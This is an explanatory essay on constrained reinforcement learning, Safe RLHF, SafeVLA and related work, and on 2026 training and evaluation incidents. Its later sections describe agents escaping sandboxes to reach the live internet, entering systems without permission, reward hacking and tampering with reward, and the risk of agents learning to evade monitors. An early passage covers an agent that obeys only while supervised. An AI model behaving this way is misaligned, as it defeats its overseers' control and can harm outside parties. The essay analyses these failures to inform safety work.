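In the simplest case, the agent has learned to avoid the wrong thing. If every cable in training was orange, the robot may have learned to avoid orange lines on the floor, and it would then drive over a black cable in the next workshop. Safety Gym's random layouts give some protection against this kind of error, but they only rearrange familiar objects.

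In the more worrying case, the agent has learned a goal that leaves out the constraint. Nick Bostrom's thought experiment concerns an AI system that makes paperclips. Suppose its designers want it to make as many as possible within the law, but it has learned only to make as many as possible. It may obey the law during training because it has no opportunity to break it, or because it has worked out that its supervisors would correct it if it did. In either case, its recorded cost matches that of an agent that has learned to respect the law.

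Alignment researchers call this a failure of inner alignment, meaning the trained agent's goal differs from the training objective. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what people want. A cost limit is part of the training objective, so it mainly addresses outer alignment, as Hubinger said. Even a perfect limit can't ensure that the agent's own goal includes it.

The limit may still be useful after training, as an alarm. Operators can keep measuring the cost and shut the agent down if the cost rises above the limit. This works only if they can see the harm, the harm is small enough to survive, and the agent lets them shut it down. The last condition is the problem of corrigibility that Hubinger began with.

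## Has constrained reinforcement learning been used on language models and other general agents?

Since 2023, researchers have used constrained RL to train language models and robots that follow written instructions. Their main results come from small language models and simulated homes, and it is unclear whether any leading AI company trains its products this way.

A language model can be treated as a policy. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

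### Safe RLHF

In ordinary RLHF, a labeler says which of two answers is better overall. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so the labeler has to decide how much each quality counts. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked labelers to judge the two qualities separately and treated harmfulness as a cost. They did three rounds of training this way.

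1. **Collect prompts and answers.** The language model writes three to six different answers to each prompt. From the second round on, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the prompts that succeeded.
2. **Label the answers.** Crowdworkers mark an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also compare answers in pairs, ranking them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
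3. **Fit two models.** A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
4. **Train the language model.** The Lagrangian method uses the scores from both models.

The safety labels give the cost a meaningful zero point. Roughly speaking, the cost model's probability that answer y to prompt x is harmful is

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C(x, y)))

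A cost of 0 means 50%, a cost of 2 means 88%, and a cost of −2 means 12%. The reward has no such zero point, because rankings only show which answer is better.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. This is hard to guarantee with RL, so they limited the average instead:

maximise the average of R(x, y) subject to the average of C(x, y) ≤ d

The developer chooses the threshold d. As in Safety Gym, the average can hide bad cases, but negative costs make the problem worse. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero, even though the cost model rates the tenth as almost certainly harmful. A Safety Gym robot can't offset high costs this way, because its cost is never negative.

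### How much safer did the model become?

The team started with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model based on Meta's LLaMA. Crowdworkers rated 53.08% of its answers to the team's test prompts as harmful. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share fell to 2.45%.

The model also became more helpful. In comparisons by human judges, its Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would therefore prefer the new model's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. When GPT-4 judged the same models, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

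People confirmed this large improvement, which matters because the training had optimised against a cost model. But the team's own crowdworkers did the judging, and many of the test prompts came from the team's 14 categories or its own attempts to provoke the model. The result shows that the model avoided harm as the project defined it, but is weaker evidence about other kinds of harm.

The drop to 2.45% also can't be credited to the constraint alone, because each round brought new labels and, after the first, new attack prompts. Comparing Safe RLHF with fixed penalties is a better test of the constraint. Dai and colleagues tried seven penalty weights from 0.01 to 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 or less, or of 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

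The duality result implies that some fixed penalty weight should allow a policy as good as the best constrained one. The seven weights tested may have missed it, or training may go better when the penalty can change along the way. Testing more weights around 1 and 2 would help separate these explanations.

Crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%). They still disagreed often, so the cost model learned from inconsistent labels. When fitted to data from all three rounds, it classified answers as safe or unsafe with 86% accuracy and ranked pairs by harmfulness with 70% accuracy.

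Dai and colleagues note that their method handled only single questions and answers, not longer conversations, and that collecting the labels was expensive. They also recommend additional checks before and after the model answers, so they did not regard the training as sufficient protection.

Later researchers tried to give the method stronger formal guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* does not formally guarantee that the trained model is likely to meet its constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two new algorithms converge to the best constrained policy. The algorithms learn from human feedback without a reward model and allow for conversations of any length.

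*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets a stricter goal, closer to Safety Gym's original subject. Every policy run during training must stay within the limits on harm, including the slightly altered policies used to collect feedback. The paper guarantees this with high probability, but only for harm that shows up in the feedback.

### Limits on the reward

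A reward model only estimates what people want, and a language model can learn to exploit its errors. For example, it may write longer and longer answers because the reward model slightly favours length. The predicted reward then keeps rising while people's opinion of the answers falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used constraints to stop training from optimizing a reward too far, rather than to limit harm. They first posted the paper in October 2023, the same month as *Safe RLHF*.

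The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. Each reply received two automatic scores, one for how closely its wording matched a reference reply and one for whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged overall quality by averaging several other automatic measures of the text.

When the team trained the model on either score alone, quality rose at first and then fell. They called the score at which quality peaked the proxy point. Because the two scores are related, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points, so the team fitted a surface to data from many runs to find it. They then compared several ways of using these points.

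| Method | What the model maximises | Constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of the scores | Stay close to the original model | Baseline |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the scores | Stay close, and keep each score at or below its proxy point | Worse than the two methods below |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Each score at or above its proxy point | Better than PPO |
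| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Each score exactly at its proxy point | Slightly better than μ-PPO by the end |

The most successful method, ξ-PPO, allows the multiplier on a score to become negative. The model then loses reward for scoring too high, which ordinary RLHF never penalises. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. ξ-PPO also held up better than PPO when the team trained both for three times as long.

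Moskovitz and colleagues gave PPO as many tuning runs as they had used to find the proxy points, so the comparison was reasonably fair. But they tested only one small model with two scores, and no person rated its replies. They also acknowledge that every method they tried needs some access to the true measure of quality. This seriously limits the methods' use for safety, because a developer who can't recognise a harm can't find the point at which a reward model starts to reward it.

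Overoptimisation remains a problem. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model and in systems that generate several answers and pick the one with the best score. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows it, but each retraining helps less than the one before. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses constrained RLHF as a baseline for its own method, with a reward model based on a language model in place of the simpler automatic scores.

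### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such models with a cost limit, mainly in simulated homes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both.

The team wrote rules for five kinds of danger, such as getting stuck in a corner, knocking over fragile objects near the target, and touching a hot stove. The simulator added 1 to the cost for each violation. As in Safety Gym, code detected the violations, and GPT-4 only turned records of unsafe events into written descriptions.

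The SafeVLA paper compares its method with FLaRe, an existing method that uses RL only to improve task success, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts a fixed penalty for cost. The table shows each method's success rate, followed by its average cost per episode.

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with a fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
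| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA had an 84% lower total cost than FLaRe and succeeded slightly more often. In a further test with impossible tasks, FLaRe's robot had an average cost of 72, partly because it repeatedly collided with things. SafeVLA's robot had a cost of 2.2 and tended to stop moving after a while. This is useful evidence because a robot should avoid causing damage even when it fails at its task.

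Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost that FLaRe reached, rather than basing it on what a household would accept. For the task that combines finding and picking up objects, the limit was roughly 8.7 violations per episode. SafeVLA's robot met it with about eight, which would be too many in a real kitchen.

The training scenes mattered at least as much as the constraint, because a cost limit can't teach a robot to avoid dangers it hardly ever meets in training. When the team trained SafeVLA in one-room scenes without the special dangers, its cost on the object search rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly above the cost with the fixed penalty, and its success rate fell to 64.5%.

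Unfamiliar surroundings also weakened the results. The cost of finding and picking up an object rose to 15.3 with new colours, from 8.1 or 9.0 in the normal scenes (the paper gives both figures). This was still far below FLaRe's 43.4 in familiar colours. Zhang and colleagues also ran a trained policy on a real two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles while picking up an object. They published videos but no success rates or costs, so the test shows that the transfer is possible but not how reliable it is.

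SafeVLA penalizes violations during training, but nothing blocks a dangerous movement while the robot is operating. *VLSA* (2025) makes this criticism and enforces explicit constraints as the robot acts, without retraining the model. This resembles the safety layer that Dalal and colleagues put between a policy and a machine in 2018.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) uses another tool from control engineering, reachability analysis. It trains the robot to maximise reward where it can still stay safe and to recover when it gets close to danger. It reports a safety cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average over five benchmarks, and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. The safety scores for training come from a model that interprets images and follows a written rubric. This means people don't have to label every step, but the model may miss some dangers.

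*SafeDojo* (2026) takes its costs from a model that predicts future video frames, much as SafeDreamer did for simpler robots.

### Constraints from examples, and agents on a budget

Safe RLHF needs many human labels, and SafeVLA needs hand-written rules. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, instead tried to learn both the reward and the constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour. In a text game, a good example might be picking up a key, and a bad one might be drinking a poisonous potion and dying. A modified version of CPO then trains the agent on the inferred reward and constraints. The method also uses conditional value at risk to give weight to the worst outcomes.

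Chua and colleagues tested their method on navigation described in text, with danger zones that could move. The agent committed fewer violations after the zones changed, and a small language model trained with the learned constraints committed none. They call this a proof of concept. They also argue that constraints make a language model harder to trick into producing forbidden content, but avoiding marked zones on a map is much easier than recognising a disguised harmful request.

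Several newer papers apply constraints to what a language model spends, not to the harm it does:

- *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an agent a strict budget for tools that charge for each use.
- *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) trains agents to spend as little as possible while reaching a level of reliability that the user chooses.
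- *LACONIC* (2026) uses constrained RL to control the length of a model's output.
- *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) gives a reward only if the whole episode stays within its limit, which is stricter than Safe RLHF's limit on the average.

Money and tokens suit constrained RL because a program can count them exactly. The harms that a tool-using agent might cause, such as deleting the wrong files or leaking private data, are harder to define and detect. That may be one reason these four papers don't limit them, though other researchers may well have trained agents with such limits.

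### How much of this came from Safety Gym?

The Lagrangian method is much older than Safety Gym, so its use in these projects doesn't show that the benchmark influenced them. Shared researchers, shared code, or a technique developed on the benchmark's tasks would be better evidence.

Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang, Safety-Gymnasium's first and senior authors, also co-wrote *Safe RLHF* and *SafeVLA*. None of the Safety Gym paper's three authors worked on either project or on constrained RLHF. But one of them, Dario Amodei, had also co-written an influential 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. OpenAI researchers were therefore familiar with both constrained reinforcement learning and learning from human preferences four years before the Beijing group combined them in Safe RLHF.

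The evidence from code is weaker. The Beijing group publishes Safety-Gymnasium and Safe RLHF under the same account, but that doesn't mean either project uses the other's code. In the clearest case of reuse, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harmful answers with the cost model that Dai and colleagues released with Safe RLHF. That model's definition of harm comes partly from judgements crowdworkers made in 2023.

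One fairly clear line of technical influence comes from the PID paper by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, who ran their experiments on Safety Gym tasks. Moskovitz and colleagues followed it, along with other earlier work, to keep their multipliers from becoming unstable. *SafeVLA* and *LACONIC* also cite it. The benchmark thus helped researchers test ideas about multipliers that others later used or considered for much larger models.

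*Safe RLHF* is the most direct application of constraints to language models. Its main text attributes the constrained objective to a 2017 paper by Chow and colleagues and the Lagrangian method to a textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas, and doesn't cite Safety Gym. The authors surely knew the benchmark, since some of them were rebuilding it at the time. But they could have designed Safe RLHF without the benchmark, because everything the method needed from constrained RL predated it.

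Researchers can also give the benchmark too much credit. Chua and colleagues cite Ray and colleagues (2019) for Safe RLHF and its results, although the Safety Gym team trained simulated robots and only suggested combining constraints with human preferences. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) credits the 2019 paper more narrowly, as its source for PPO-Lagrangian, which is accurate for that baseline.

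### Do leading developers use it?

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives a partial view of what leading companies had published. IAPS collected every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted the 80 papers into nine approaches.

The study's summary doesn't mention constrained RL. This is only weak evidence that the subject was not a priority, because a paper on it could belong to a broader category such as learning from human feedback. The study also ends before most of the work on robots and tool-using agents described above. IAPS says companies may also have good reasons to keep some safety research unpublished, such as to avoid helping people get around their protections.

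At least one person at a leading developer worked on constrained RLHF in that period. DJ Strouse of Google DeepMind co-wrote the paper with Moskovitz, who was at University College London. This shows some interest within the company, but the experiment used GPT-2 and isn't evidence of how Google DeepMind trains its products.

Some developers have scored different qualities separately without setting a limit on any of them, which is closer to a fixed penalty than to a constraint. Dai and colleagues cite the paper on Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, as an example of setting the balance between reward and cost by hand. Moskovitz and colleagues cite a 2022 DeepMind paper by Glaese and colleagues among those that combine several reward models in fixed proportions.

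Ordinary RLHF also contains something like a constraint. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the weight on this penalty can act as a Lagrange multiplier, rising when the model has moved too far and falling when it has not. If that counts as constrained RL, then constrained RL is probably widely used. But this constraint limits only how much the model changes, so a model that was harmful to begin with could satisfy it and stay harmful.

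It is unclear whether any of these companies now trains its models with a limit on harm. Dai and colleagues released their data and training code, so a company could easily have tried the method, and it may have found that a well-tuned fixed penalty worked about as well. Companies don't have to publish what they find, and one that did adopt such a limit could publicly describe it simply as safety training.

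## Do general agents now cause harm during training, as Safety Gym's authors expected?

Ray and colleagues based their case for Safety Gym on a forecast about where developers would train AI systems. By 2019, most of RL's successes had come from simulators, where mistakes have no real consequences. The team expected useful simulators to be hard to build for very complex systems and for AI that deals with people, and thought this would "cause a shift towards training RL agents directly in the real world", where an agent's mistakes could hurt someone. They set no date and acknowledged that methods for transferring skills from simulation to reality might lessen the problem.

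The forecast covered more than robots, and the team's examples of harm included damage to power grids and false answers about medical emergencies. In its announcement, OpenAI also mentioned internet-based tasks. It wanted algorithms that are safe "even while learning", like a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

By late 2026, leading developers were training agents with web browsers and other real tools, but mostly in closed-off copies of the real world. At least one agent got out during training and contacted an outside service.

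### Training on a copy of the internet

Developers now use RL to turn language models into agents that carry out tasks with tools. Each training environment consists of a task, such as fixing a program or finding a fact, some tools, and a grader that scores the result. OpenAI's agents practise with browsers and programming tools inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company built an "offline world" of stored web pages so agents can learn to browse without accessing live websites.

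This is still simulation, and for many tasks it is probably better than Ray and colleagues expected, because a stored web page contains the same text as the original, while a simulated floor only approximates a real one. In RLHF, a reward model also partly substitutes for people, so a false answer about a medical emergency goes to the model and not to a patient. A shop that takes real orders and a colleague who replies to an email are harder to copy, and developers may yet turn to the real world to train agents that need practice with them.

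Training was also not fully separated from the real world. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI cut back its training systems' outside connections over the summer but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. When OpenAI had its own agents look for weaknesses, they found some in almost all of these services.

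### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the live internet during a search task that it should have done using only stored web pages. It sent a public chatbot a test question and then 18 requests for help with the task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

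The direct harm seems to have been slight, since the chatbot was open to the public. OpenAI still took the incident seriously because its safety argument for the run depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet. It decided not to resume training that model, and it paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. RL training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

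This partly supports the 2019 forecast. An agent's behaviour during training was serious enough for OpenAI, a leading company, to halt its main work. But OpenAI had not chosen to train that agent in the real world, and it responded by training its most advanced models without live internet access. It plans to continue doing so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". The shift to real-world training that Ray and colleagues expected may therefore still come.

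### Incidents at other stages

Most of the year's better-known incidents happened in evaluations, where developers or outside testers examine a model without updating it, even if the agent explores its surroundings. Safety Gym's cost rate averages cost over all of training, so it would leave these incidents out.

| Event in 2026 | Stage | Harm during training? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (July) | Internal evaluation | No |
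| Anthropic's Claude models enter real computer systems without permission (disclosed in July) | Evaluation in an outside company's environment | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions online (reported in August) | Evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute | No |
| OpenAI agents behave unexpectedly on US government websites (summer) | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI models reach Australian government websites | "Training and testing" | Unclear |
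| OpenAI agent contacts a public chatbot (20 September) | Training | Yes |

The one confirmed case is a minimum, because the reports leave unclear whether other incidents happened during training. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, does not link the American incidents to a stage of development. The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* mentions training and testing together in the Australian case. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but does not break that total down by stage.

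Pauses are also a poor guide to how often agents do harm in training, because companies paused for several reasons. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to RL training of its latest models intended for release. The company said it had used the time to strengthen security and extend monitoring, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. OpenAI also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did poorly in alignment tests. The company called this a different case from the training pause, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

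Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after the evaluation incidents in the table. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains the pause and describes no case in which a model harmed outsiders during training. By the end of August most of its RL training had resumed, though some environments were still waiting for manual review or a better monitor. The company later delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, a decision it said it made independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

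### Bad lessons from training

Anthropic worried mainly about what agents learn from RL, and less about what they do during training. A model trained in an environment with a flawed grader can learn to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The company found that such defects contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as exploitable graders and broken tasks.

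To see what would happen without this quality control, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, attack simulated companies and tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much.

The experiment is good evidence that flawed training can produce dangerous agents. It is weaker evidence about what caused the actual incidents, because it used a high concentration of bad environments, which normally make up a small part of training. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause.

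In reward hacking, the score for the task is itself wrong. Safety Gym does not represent this kind of failure, because its reward correctly measures progress on the task and harm occurs because the reward leaves out the hazards. A cost limit might stop some forms of cheating, but the agent would still have a reason to look for others until someone fixed the grader.

### What the developers proposed

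OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any RL run with a frontier model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries, and OpenAI extends it from deployment to training. But OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

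The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the guidelines under three headings:

- **Alignment training:** developers clean up their training tasks, and graders penalise models that exploit flaws in them.
- **Containment:** developers strengthen the sandboxes and use their own models to search for gaps.
- **Monitoring:** a live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person and can pause the run automatically.

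OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring during training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) explains that alignment is less certain at that stage, so the company cannot yet depend on the model's own behaviour to prevent harm.

Anthropic's remedies are similar. For evaluations, it built a classifier that detects escape attempts, blocks them before they take effect and alerts a person. It put a modified version into its higher-risk RL environments. The classifier resembles the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues more than any other safe RL method from before 2019. But their layer needed only a simple model of a machine, while the classifier has to recognise bad intentions or unusual behaviour in an open-ended task.

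Neither Anthropic's post nor The Indian Express's account of OpenAI's guidelines mentions constrained RL. The omissions are weak evidence about whether either company uses the method, but better evidence that neither saw it as a main answer to these incidents.

OpenAI's guidelines do contain something like a cost limit. They recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are in a test and setting thresholds that block further progress. These thresholds limit a separately measured quantity, but developers enforce them by holding back the model rather than by using an algorithm that adjusts a penalty. This is closer to the hazard analysis and standard procedures that Achiam asked for in his 2021 thesis than to the algorithms he had worked on.

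### Why a cost limit fits these incidents poorly

According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI's reward signal already correctly penalised the behaviour in the September incident, but the penalty did not prevent it. A penalty makes an action less likely after the agent has tried it, whereas OpenAI needed to stop the behaviour from happening at all.

A Lagrangian method would increase the penalty over time, but rare events give it little to learn from. Suppose an agent escapes in one training episode out of a million, an escape has a cost of 1, and the algorithm updates its penalty after every 10,000 episodes. About 99 out of 100 updates will be based on batches with no escapes. With a limit of zero and a step size of 0.1, a batch with one escape raises the penalty by only 0.1 × 1/10,000 = 0.00001. If solving the task earns a reward of 1, the agent would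 have to escape 100,000 times before the penalty matched the reward. The designer could assign a much higher cost to each escape, but the penalty would still start to rise only after the first escape. In Safety Gym, by contrast, agents trained without constraints entered hazards so often that every batch contained plenty of violations to learn from.

A positive limit would be hard to defend here, because even one escape per 100,000 episodes permits 50 in a run of 5 million. A limit of zero falls outside the theorem that equates a limit with the right penalty, because no policy here can have a cost below zero.

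The designer also has to know what to count as a cost. OpenAI could have counted any contact with the live internet, and apparently did penalise it in some form. Listing every other way an agent might misuse its tools would be much harder.

Near misses offer the most promising way around these problems. The agent in the September incident failed several times before it got through. Failed attempts are harmless and probably more common than successful ones, so an algorithm could learn from them by treating each one as a cost. An agent that learned to stop trying would be safer even if the sandbox had a gap.

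But training an agent on a monitor's output can teach it to evade the monitor. Anthropic changed its classifier for RL environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. For the same reason, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A cost based on firm evidence, such as a network log, would be less vulnerable than one based on what the agent appears to be thinking. Developers would still need some monitors they never use for training, so that an agent gets no practice at fooling them.

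### Reporting a cost rate

Safety Gym's scoring may be more useful to these companies than its algorithms. Developers could report a cost rate, such as the number of unauthorised actions per million training episodes, without using constrained RL.

In 2026 developers mostly reported individual incidents, response times and totals. A total such as 100 organisations is hard to interpret without knowing how much the agents did. Suppose one training run has 4 unauthorised contacts in 2 million episodes, and a later run has 10 in 50 million. The rate falls from 2 to 0.2 per million episodes, but the later run affects more outsiders. Developers should therefore publish both the rate and the total.

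An incident rate would also help with safety cases. If a run has no incidents in 3 million independent episodes, a standard calculation puts the true rate below about 1 per million with 95% confidence. Real training episodes are not fully independent, and the policy keeps changing, so the result would not guarantee the safety of the next million episodes, but it would give reviewers stronger evidence than the company's statement that it had seen no problems.

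OpenAI has asked for a different kind of common measure. On 30 November it proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass certain capability thresholds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI would set these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that the first should focus on whether developers can monitor the model reliably. The company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. A shared requirement to report cost rates could similarly protect a company that publishes an embarrassing figure, because its rivals would have to publish theirs.

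Companies would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. A message to a public chatbot and a break-in at another company should not count equally. A developer with poor monitoring would also report a lower rate than one that looked harder. In an outside review published in October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's internal systems had a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.
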